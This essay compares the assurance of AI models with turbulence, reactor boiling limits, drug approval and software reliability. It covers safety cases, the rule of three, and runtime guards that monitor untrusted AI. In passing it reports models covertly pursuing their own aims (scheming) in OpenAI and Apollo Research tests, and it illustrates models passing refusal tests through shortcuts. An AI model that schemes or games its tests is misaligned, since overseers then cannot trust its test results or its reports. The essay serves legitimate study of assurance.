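# Assuring Systems That Cannot Be Predicted: Turbulence, Combustion, Chaos, Drugs and AI

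## What assurance requires, and what it means for a system to be unpredictable

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system's harmful failures will stay below a stated bound. Aviation authorities ask for it before an airliner carries passengers, nuclear regulators before a reactor starts up, and drug regulators before a medicine goes on sale. In several of these fields, experts cannot calculate from first principles how a system will behave. Nobody can compute every eddy in the air around an aircraft, and some drugs reached patients long before anyone knew how they worked. Developers now sell AI models whose inner workings they understand poorly, and people disagree about what lesson to draw from the older fields. Some writers infer that developers could assure an AI model without any theory that predicts its behaviour. Others reply that assurance depends on such a theory,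 and that the older fields have more of it than the first group acknowledges.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as good reasons to believe that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them no more often than a stated bound, such as once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The bound is the important part of the definition. Making a system more reliable does not amount to assurance unless someone also states a bound on its failures and justifies it. Bounds vary widely. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure for an airliner at about one in a billion flight hours, and they would call a bound of one in a thousand weak assurance.

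Engineers usually justify such a claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases at AISI*, a work plan from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, both take the idea from a British Ministry of Defence standard. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective must concern an outcome, so "the developer ran the best available tests" does not qualify. Their example for an AI system is a yearly chance below one in ten million of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. Critics object that a safety case can give a false sense of security, because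 a sound one is hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

For example, suppose a steel beam spans four metres and has to carry 20 kilonewtons, the weight of about two tonnes, at its middle. The largest bending moment is the load times the span divided by four, which is 20 kilonewton-metres. Dividing this by the section modulus, which depends only on the beam's cross-section and is 200 cubic centimetres here, gives a peak stress of 100 megapascals. The steel starts to bend permanently at 250 megapascals, so the beam could take two and a half times the load, leaving aside its own weight.

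The calculation is the argument in this small safety case. The objective is that the beam never bends permanently, the evidence is the steelmaker's test results and the drawings, and the scope is this load on a beam free of rust and braced against twisting. Nobody has to hang two tonnes from the beam ten thousand times, because the theory covers loads that nobody has tried. But even this textbook case needs measurement as well as theory, since the figure of 250 came from pulling steel samples apart in a machine, not from the physics of iron atoms.

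### Exact course, statistics and mechanism

When people call a system unpredictable, they may mean that nobody can say what it will do at a given moment (its exact course), how often it will do each thing (its statistics), or which parts and processes produce the behaviour (its mechanism). A system is often unpredictable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a casino can estimate what a dice table will earn this year without being able to predict the next throw.

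Assurance means bounding how often a system fails, so it needs statistics, at least for the tail of the distribution, where the harm lies. It usually doesn't need to predict the system's exact course. Knowing the mechanism, or why something happens, helps less directly, by giving a reason to expect that frequencies measured in one place will hold in another. The two camps disagree mostly about how well anything else can substitute for that reason.

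The weather is the standard example of chaos. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well, but small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day some weeks ahead is worthless. They still know the weather's statistics, such as how often it rains in Oslo in March.

Turbulence, the irregular swirling of fast-moving fluids, also obeys known equations, and its exact course cannot be calculated either. But its statistics are harder to derive than those of dice, so for most flows engineers have had to measure them. *Stochastic Approach to Turbulence* (2022) recounts that physicists could not reconstruct turbulence from first principles and turned to describing it statistically. Kolmogorov's 1941 theory succeeded in part, for instance with the energy spectrum, which is how the energy of the motion divides among large and small eddies. Although the equations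 are known, turbulence remains unsolved, according to *Resource Letter TF-1*, an older guide to the literature, in the sense that nobody has a clear physical understanding of what they observe.

Rocket engines can suffer from combustion instability. Pressure waves in the chamber disturb the burning, and if the burning releases heat at the right point in the wave, it strengthens the wave, sometimes enough to destroy the engine. Engineers understand this loop in outline, but they have mostly lacked a reliable way to calculate whether a new design will damp the waves or amplify them.

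A drug's mechanism may be only partly understood or unknown, and no doctor can predict which patients will get a rash. The statistics come from giving the drug to people and counting the outcomes.

### Correlations, ranges and margins

People in all these fields rely on some predictive regularity, a stable relation that lets them extend their observations to conditions they have not observed. The beam formula is a regularity that follows from mechanics. An empirical correlation is a formula fitted to measurements, which engineers use without deriving it from theory.

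Nuclear engineering has a well-documented example. Water boiling along a reactor's fuel rods carries heat away very effectively, up to a point. Past that point the boiling changes, the water removes much less heat, and the metal around the fuel can soften or melt. Engineers find the point by experiment. They put a bundle of heater rods in flowing water and raise the power until the temperature measured on one of the rods jumps, typically by 11 to 28 degrees Celsius in under a second. They then fit a formula that relates the critical heat to the local flow. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft guide by staff of the US nuclear regulator, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019) say such formulas still rely more on data than on first-principles physics, though physics often suggests their shape. They also say engineers should not use a formula outside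 the range of the data that validated it.

That span of conditions is the validated range. Predictions can be worse in some parts of this range than in others, and Kaizer (2015) set out to show that the usual checks on these boiling formulas may miss those parts. An average error over the whole data set would hide them.

The test also has to resemble actual use, including in what the analyst is allowed to know. In a worked example from Kaizer and colleagues, the computer code divides a bundle of 25 rods into 1,728 small volumes and makes a separate prediction for each. The experiment shows roughly where the boiling changed, but the usual practice is to compare formula and measurement at the volume that the code identifies as closest to the transition, because in a working reactor nobody will have the experiment's result to go by.

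Margin is the distance engineers keep between expected conditions and the point of failure. For pressurised-water reactors, they express it as a ratio: the predicted critical heat flux, at which the boiling changes, divided by the actual heat flux at the same place. If the predicted critical heat flux is 1.8 megawatts per square metre and the fuel there gives off 1.2, the ratio is 1.5. Because the formula used for the prediction is somewhat wrong, the boiling could change even when the ratio is slightly above 1. Engineers therefore need some measure of the error to judge whether a margin is wide enough, and guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysts confirm that the combined uncertainty is smaller than the design margin.

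Kaizer and colleagues distinguish error, the gap between predictions and measurements already made, from uncertainty, which concerns future predictions. To estimate uncertainty from error, an engineer has to assume stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the process stay the same between observation and use. A roulette wheel stops being stationary as its bearing wears. Software may also stop being stationary, and Bloomfield and Rushby list updates, exposure to attackers, and internal state that builds up over time among the causes. A margin can absorb a little drift, but it does not help much when the process has turned into a different one.

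### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose now that there is no formula at all, only a series of trials in which nothing went wrong. How low must the failure rate be? Let each trial fail with an unknown probability p. The chance that n trials in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the clean run becomes, so one can look for the value of p at which a clean run would turn up only one time in twenty:

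(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and because ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such test series would have contained at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

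For n = 1,500 the bound is 3/1,500, or one in 500. (The exact solution is 0.001995, rather than 0.002.) A sample of 1,500 is realistic for a new drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life, expects about 1,500 people in total to have taken a drug during its development. It also accepts 100 patients followed for a year, and states that if none of them has a serious adverse event, the true yearly incidence is probably no more than 3%, which matches the rule's bound of 3/100.

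One in 500 is a loose bound if millions of people will take the drug. A side effect that occurs in one user in 1,000 has a 22% chance (0.999^1,500) of not appearing among 1,500 patients.

Even the loose bound assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Fifteen hundred patients from fifteen families may provide little more information than fifteen patients if relatives break down the drug in the same way. The trials must also be drawn from the same mix of conditions as later use, so a self-driving car's spotless record in Arizona establishes no bound for driving in Norwegian snow. Bloomfield and Rushby find this demanding even for modest targets. Testers need an accurate picture of the situations of actual use so that they can sample from them at random, and using the system haphazardly for a long time does not count as random sampling. They then have to reproduce the real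 environment and judge correctly whether each trial passed.

The rule of three is impractical for strict targets. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a laxer standard, even odds that the next stretch will be as free of failures as the last, and still arrive at a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would take more than a century. Regulators still certify airliners, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to engineers also understanding the design well enough to argue that it has few or no faults.

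### Why nobody derives a trained network's behaviour from its weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps governed by a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into making one: an architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), a body of data, a loss that measures how badly the network does on the data, and a learning rule. In its basic form the rule is

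new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss),

where the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. A computer starts from random weights and applies the rule over and over. No programmer writes down how the finished model is to answer a question about medicine. Designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it.

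Researchers can record every weight at every step of training, and Simon and colleagues hold that complexity, not opacity, is the obstacle to a theory. Anyone with the weights can give the model an input and see the output, but this reveals its behaviour only one case at a time. Deriving the behaviour would mean showing from the weights, without trying the inputs, that the model will never do a certain thing, or will do it less than once in a million uses. Nobody knows how to do this for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available.

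AI is in a way the reverse of the weather. A computer can produce the exact course of any single run of a network running on its own, but not once the model is talking to people and using tools. We don't know the mechanism, so we also lack the statistics over all the situations that nobody has tried.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and has succeeded in some cases. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the field's central open question is whether its techniques will scale from narrow behaviours and smaller systems to frontier models. Simon and colleagues are confident that a mathematical theory of learning is coming, and hope it will give AI safety a rigorous foundation. But the theory they see emerging describes coarse aggregates, and prioritises accurate descriptions of the average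 case over worst-case bounds. Assurance is about rare failures, so it would still need a good deal more even if that programme succeeded.

The methods built around correlations do not transfer easily either. Engineers can state the validated range of a boiling formula in terms of quantities such as pressure and flow. It is far from clear which quantities would define the range for a model that people use for tax advice, poetry and running other software. A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is trying to write a credibility framework for machine-learned models, and the first difficulty that *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists is the breadth of their uses.

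The lack of a predictive theory may rule out assurance or only change its form. If only a theory can justify extending conclusions from tested cases to untested ones, as mechanics does for the beam, then testing alone will never complete a safety case for a frontier model. If fitted regularities, wide margins and cautious use can justify it, somebody could still write a safety case, though it would look different and claim less.

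## The view that assurance needs a theory of the system

Carmakers crash a few cars at a few speeds, and regulators infer from the results how well other cars of the same model will protect people in real crashes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that physics justifies this inference, and that nothing in science justifies a comparable inference for AI models.

Their simplified version of the physics is Newton's second law, F = m × a. In a crash, the force on a car is its mass times its deceleration. A slower crash means less deceleration and less force, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. Calculating the deceleration from the speed also requires the stopping distance. If the front crumples by 60 centimetres, stopping from 50 km/h takes an average deceleration of v²/2d = 13.9²/1.2 ≈ 161 metres per second squared,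 about 16 times gravity. Stopping from 25 km/h over the same distance takes about 4 times gravity.

They argue from this example that a test is useful to a regulator only if its result extends to cases outside the test. Extending the result requires a causal theory, an account of which quantities matter and how they produce the outcome. The theory also helps testers choose tests. Because force rises with speed, for example, they can stage a fast crash and skip the slow ones. Deep learning, the method behind today's well-known AI models, has no such theory, because nobody can list the patterns a model has picked up in training. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot choose representative tests, and that a good score on a test of any size is not reliable evidence of how a model will handle later requests.

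They illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it with six requests, three dangerous and three harmless. All three dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do, so a model could score six out of six by refusing any request with that word in it. It would then comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb". The dangerous requests also all contain "bomb", so a model that refused any request containing that word would pass too. Researchers have found real models taking similar shortcuts, such as labelling every sports picture as tennis. Those findings are years old and come from much smaller models, but the argument depends only on nobody being able to say which shortcuts today's models take.

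Six requests are very few. A large random sample of real conversations would soon expose the "help" rule, and the rule of three would bound the rate of any remaining failures. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep modifying their models until they pass, which fits the models to the quirks of the test, even when the test is hidden. That is a good reason to distrust a test that developers have used many times, but it doesn't apply to a fresh random sample. The difficulty with a fresh sample is that people may ask for different things next year. The claim about tests of any size therefore goes too far, but it holds for requests unlike those in the sample.

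Examining the network directly does not avoid the problem either. Proving that a language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network might be easier. Still, Stanovsky and colleagues think current proof methods fall far short of what a regulator would need.

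### Drugs, earthquakes and the best available theory

Stanovsky and colleagues expect the objection that regulators in other fields manage without much theory. Approved drugs have side effects that nobody can explain, and governments regulate despite great uncertainty about climate and earthquakes. They answer that regulation rests on the best causal theory science can provide at the time, even if that theory is incomplete or partly inaccurate. When a car or a drug does unexpected harm, scientists can correct the theory and regulators can then correct the rules. They argue that this isn't possible for deep learning, which has no such theory.

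This view works fairly well for earthquakes. Nobody can predict the date of the next one, but a building code mostly regulates buildings, and engineers can use mechanics to predict how a steel frame will respond to a given amount of shaking. The theory covers the part that the regulator controls. Scientists also know the physics of the climate well.

Drugs are harder for them. The theory they offer is a single equation for weight-based dosing:

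dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram.

They say it guides the choice of patients for a trial and lets results from patients of a certain weight apply to later patients of similar weight. They concede in a footnote that real trials also take account of sex, age and much else.

But this equation, unlike Newton's law, is an empirical correlation. It is an instruction to doctors, and somebody had to find the dose per kilogram by giving the drug to people. Even the proportionality is partly a convenience. Suppose a trial shows that 5 milligrams per kilogram suits patients who weigh 60 kilograms, so they get 300 milligrams. A patient who weighs 120 kilograms would get 600. But pharmacologists often assume that the rate at which the body clears a drug is proportional to weight to the power of 0.75. On that assumption, the heavier patient clears the drug only 1.68 times as fast and should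 get about 505 milligrams, so the equation's dose is 19% too high. Within the range of weights that the trials covered, a doctor can use the equation without knowing how the drug works.

If weight-based dosing meets the requirement, then meeting it doesn't take a causal theory, only a variable known to matter, an outcome that changes gradually with that variable, and enough data. Researchers might find a regularity like that in AI models by measurement alone. "The best theory available" also sets no minimum, so somebody could claim to meet the requirement with the partial theory of learning that Simon and colleagues describe. The history that Stanovsky and colleagues cite can also be used against the requirement. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, American regulators demanded stricter trials and proof that drugs work, which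 meant more measurement rather than more theory.

A narrower claim still holds. Anyone who extends a test result to new cases needs a reason, apart from the test itself, to expect similar cases to turn out similarly, and needs to know what makes cases similar. In drug testing, part of that reason is that two patients of the same weight share most of their biology. With the talking toy, nobody knows whether the model treats two requests as alike because both are dangerous or because both contain "help".

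Stanovsky and colleagues expect no guarantee for the models, so they would regulate how the models are used. Where a malfunction would be serious, as in medical devices or border control, a human would have to oversee every decision and answer for it, however well the model scored. Games and spam filters would instead carry warning labels, like those on cigarettes, and users would decide for themselves. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some studies cast doubt on whether warning labels change behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people supervising an automated system typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

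### Programs have no breaking load

The problem of similarity is older than deep learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised it in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* about ordinary programs, which people write line by line and can read. Engineers often build physical things to withstand more stress than they expect, and infer that what survives the greater stress will survive the lesser. This inference holds only if behaviour changes continuously and some identifiable stress causes the failures. Software normally meets neither condition, and fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of.

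For example, a beam that carries 20 kilonewtons will carry 15. A program that handles 28 February and 1 March correctly for three years may still fail on 29 February, though that date is not a heavier load in any sense. Physical products can have the same problem when they include a decision, such as whether to fire an airbag. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars killed some children and short drivers in low-speed crashes that they would otherwise have survived. Newton's law still held, but because an airbag either fires or doesn't, the danger to the passenger need not fall steadily as speed falls.

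Without continuity, testers can only count, and Littlewood and Strigini work out how little counting achieves. Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour, and that before testing every value of λ seems equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible, and the weight on each value of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), averaged with those weights:

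R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, the even odds behind Bloomfield and Rushby's billion hours. A thousand clean hours give a one in ten chance of another 9,000, and about one in a thousand of another million.

The starting assumption is odd, as they admit, since it treats a million failures an hour as no less likely than one a year. One can instead start with weights proportional to 1/√λ, which favour low failure rates. The answer then becomes the square root of t₀/(t₀ + t), and the even-odds point moves from t₀ to 3t₀. But this threefold gain helps little when someone has tested for a thousand hours and needs a million.

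Testers might also begin with substantial confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. In one of their solutions, this person must put the chance at 46% before the test, and a thousand hours without failure raises it only to 50%.

They find no source that could justify so much initial confidence in complex software. If nothing is known about a development method beforehand and it then succeeds n times out of n, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Having several teams write the same program helps less than one would hope, because some inputs are hard for every team. Mathematical proofs cover a formal description of the program and its surroundings,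 which may not match the real ones. Debugging also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini still think testing can establish modest reliability, often accurately. They also accept that some complex software is extremely reliable, but hold that people learn this only from long use. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

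They advise designers not to depend on a level of software reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Designers should put the safety functions into small, separate subsystems that are easier to analyse, and arrange the surrounding plant so that it can tolerate the software failing. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach, and never let safety analysts assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

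### Guards around what nobody understands

Airliners are a difficult case for so strict a view. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation authorities for certifying flight software on the basis of good practice, without any figure for its failure rate. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements, although the checks are mostly code reviews, automated analysis and testing. The accidents came from mistakes about what the system should do. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not provided for the failure of a single sensor.

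Bloomfield and Rushby credit the good record to engineers' understanding of the design, and they estimate how much further that understanding lets engineers predict from testing. If it makes reviewers 95% confident that the system has no faults, then n hours of testing without failure support a prediction of roughly 10n further failure-free hours, instead of n. For the first year of a small fleet, engineers might need confidence in 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing, or a little over a year on one machine. Each year of service without failure then supports a prediction for the next. This still assumes stationarity, so the prediction has to be justified again after every software update.

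Machine learning removes the reviewers' contribution. Bloomfield and Rushby think we can only hope that a network that handles its training examples will handle similar ones, and that it is currently infeasible to gain the understanding that strong assurance requires. They would accept statistical testing for modest claims if it meets the statistical conditions, but typical AI benchmarks don't meet them.

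Fixing faults as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which shows up once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each of which shows up once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, developers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1,000 in the second, and repairing those 1,000 lowers its failure rate by just 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that general-purpose models resemble the second system, though the example is only an illustration.

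Their alternative is to leave the AI component untrusted and add a guard, a separate system that checks what the component does while it runs and steps in when an action would break a safety rule. In their simplest example, AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. Engineers can assure both systems in the traditional way, and they do not need a theory of the AI because the safety claim does not depend on the AI.

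Self-driving cars are harder to guard because the guard has to recognise what is on the road, which usually also takes machine learning. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software classified her as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle, and because the label kept changing, it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have made the same mistake.

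Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour several layers: two perception systems of different design, a guard that checks the car's planned actions against their combined picture, and a simple conventional system that detects obstacles and brakes. The assurance comes from the braking system, so the learned layers above it only have to keep emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate, which is a much weaker requirement. However, braking does not prevent every accident, and an American study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories.

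Guards are less effective for a general-purpose model because its hazards depend on what people use it for, which a guard may be unable to detect. When someone asks for a smoother version of an essay, for example, a guard cannot determine whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Safeguards trained into the model itself may reduce harm, but they are subject to the model's errors, so Bloomfield and Rushby do not count them as assurance. They want developers to provide interfaces for the builders of each application to attach outside checks, and they expect only weak assurance from general rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, even urge people to stop trying to align AI models, meaning to give them the right aims, and to work on using them safely instead. They ask governments to regulate the deployed system and,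 for high-risk uses, to encourage or require external monitoring and designs that fail safely.

Guarding also changes how much theory the view requires. Bloomfield and Rushby describe operating regions in which a system stays safe, and observe that engineers can keep it within such a region with limited understanding of what goes on inside. Reactor operators, for example, watch a few pressures, temperatures and flows rather than every part of the core. But somebody must know that these readings show when the reactor is close to danger. That knowledge comes from physics and from boiling experiments of the kind Kaizer and colleagues discuss. Nobody has a comparable short list of readings for a general-purpose AI model.

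### Safety from the way a system is made

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) look at how developers make a system to find the missing reasons for thinking it safe. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not because nothing went wrong in tests. Testing what a bird strike does to a propeller is one step among many. They object that most safety cases proposed for frontier models concentrate on the moment of release and amount to a claim that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. They add that the success of safety cases in other industries, which proponents often cite, does not support these safety cases if developers borrow the name without the methods.

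Feakins and colleagues want a safety case that begins with development and continues until the developer retires the model. Developers would first identify the hazards, then remove those they can and reduce the others, keeping a log throughout. One hazard might be that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. The training data contain relevant chemistry and are too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human ratings to refuse such requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a designated person has to accept it or pay for further measures. British practice is to keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. They acknowledge that this comparison is difficult when the possible harm includes human extinction, because its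 severity then appears infinite.

A record of careful decisions supports a safety claim only as far as somebody knows what the decisions achieved. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate the effect on its strength, but a developer who removes documents from the training data, or adds a round of training, mostly learns the effect by testing the model afterwards. Feakins and colleagues give one such case as an example of risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported reducing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages are test results, and they hold for ordinary use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests.

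## The view that testing can stand in for theory

People who think testing can replace theory usually start from medicine. In the 1790s the English doctor Edward Jenner developed a vaccine against smallpox. Nobody had yet discovered viruses, and the leading account of infectious disease blamed foul-smelling fumes. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, the lawyer Matt Scherer (2017) uses this case to argue that ignorance of how deep learning systems work is no reason to ban them. Doctors still prescribe many drugs, especially psychiatric ones, whose workings researchers understand only partly or barely at all. Tricyclic antidepressants, for example, seem to help with both depression and nerve pain, and pharmacologists have only hypotheses about why. Governments allow such drugs but make manufacturers test them thoroughly first. Scherer infers that developers should test an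 AI system rigorously before selling it, at least if its own designers cannot follow its decisions.

Country people had noticed that milkmaids who caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not seem to catch smallpox. Jenner gave a boy cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. So Jenner knew a regularity that let him make a prediction, and he tested it by trying to cause the disease, although he could not have explained why the regularity held.

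Scherer is more cautious about AI than his examples might suggest. He doubts that regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would be practical or effective for such a complex digital technology, and expects courts to push companies to test more instead. He also thinks risks are harder to manage when designers don't understand their own program than when they understand it but can't predict how it will interact with other programs. The second situation apparently arose in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

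Regulating AI like drugs has since become a political demand. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that published Scherer's essay, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development and preferred pharmaceutical-style oversight to industry self-regulation.

### How much anyone knows about approved drugs

American drug law supports Scherer's main point. According to the review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a manufacturer can get FDA approval without knowing a drug's mechanism if the drug shows safety and some efficacy. The review's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose action is still only partly understood. If nobody knew how a drug worked, the 1997 *Code of Federal Regulations*, the collected rules of federal agencies, required the manufacturer to state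 on the label that the information was lacking. "Mechanism of action" is now a standard heading on the label, according to the Code's online edition, the eCFR.

The rules for the rest of the label put observation ahead of theory. Under the 2017 edition of the code, a manufacturer generally needs adequate, well-controlled studies to support each use it claims for a drug. In the "contraindications" section, which covers situations in which a patient should not take the drug, it must list known hazards and leave out theoretical possibilities. It must also add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a serious hazard, without waiting for proof.

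But these rules also rely on theory. Manufacturers have to describe hazards expected for the drug's whole pharmacological class, and serious poisoning in animals can justify the most prominent kind of warning when there are no data from patients. Both rules assume that similar compounds, or similar bodies, will behave similarly. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* adds that developers may shorten or skip phase 2, the middle stage of clinical trials, when they understand the mechanism well. Regulators seem to treat understanding and testing as partial substitutes.

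Drugs of unknown mechanism are also rarer than people often suppose. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, cite earlier counts in which 7% of approved drugs had no known target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. They began with 1,382 approved drugs in a public database. After they excluded skin creams, diagnostic agents and others for which the question made little sense, 78 had no known target. They then used a program to compare each drug's structure with compounds known to bind to more than 2,500 targets. For many of the drugs, researchers had already published a target that was missing from the database. In the end, only 13 drugs, or about 1%, were left without a target. In a worldwide collection of 1,431 drugs, the share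 without a target fell from about a quarter to 3 or 4%.

The 7% and 18% figures partly reflect gaps in databases, so they don't show that regulators approve that many drugs blindly. But researchers can know a drug's target without knowing why the drug works. Common antidepressants such as fluoxetine block the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and researchers still dispute why this would relieve depression. Cloperastine, a cough medicine, was known to block histamine, which explains why it causes drowsiness but not how it affects coughs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found that it also binds strongly to another receptor that earlier work had linked to coughing.

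Sometimes the accepted explanation of how a drug works is wrong. Pharmacologists believed that benzquinamide, a drug against nausea, acted on certain histamine and muscarinic receptors, but tests found no substantial effect on them. A doctor who had relied on trials in patients could keep using the drug as before, because the trial results did not depend on the explanation.

### Accuracy before explanation

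In medical ethics, defenders of opaque diagnostic software go further and argue that where theory is weak, demonstrated accuracy deserves more trust than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know how lithium stabilises mood after prescribing it for more than half a century.

Some treatments with persuasive explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle under it, because they believed taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. Researchers also hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large American trial early because people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths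 than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and roughly half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there, although their developers normally had a biological reason to expect success.

In each of these cases a good trial corrected a weak theory, which is strong evidence for putting the trial first. But doctors also had to decide that the results would hold for later patients, and the trial alone couldn't establish that. A neural network, for example, predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than simpler methods, but it ranked people with asthma as safer than average. The ranking was right for the hospitals' records because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the care that made the scores accurate.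 Testing on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because recognizing it required already knowing that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma.

Defenders of opaque software reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. They would permit each system only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would have to look for circumstances in which the system becomes inaccurate, compare it with ordinary care in trials on new patients, and keep auditing it afterwards.

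This is a good answer for a program that only looks for disease in photographs of the retina. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, which people use for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Blackman reviewed both sides of the medical debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### The alchemy dispute

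AI researchers had a similar argument in December 2017 at the machine learning conference NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for earlier work with Ben Recht, said that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that practitioners were accumulating tricks that worked without understanding why. Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He attributed this to theorists preferring simple phenomena and taking up a complicated one only when it has become useful.

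LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Neural networks worked well, but researchers abandoned them for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer. He compared this to looking for your keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

This argument is persuasive about invention, but assurance is different. An inventor can learn from a device that fails, while a regulator has to decide whether other people should be exposed to it. Steam engines and aircraft are the most relevant of LeCun's examples because both could kill people.

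The main danger of a steam engine was that its boiler would burst. Thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot founded in 1824, about half a century after James Watt's first engines, explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but engineers can't use it to predict when a riveted iron plate will give way. In 1865, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded, and more than a thousand people died. Engineers made boilers safer with better plates, safety valves, inspections and pressure tests. In a pressure test, they filled a boiler with cold water and pumped it above its working pressure. A boiler that held at the higher pressure would hold at the lower one, at least until it corroded. Littlewood and Strigini say software does not allow this kind of inference.

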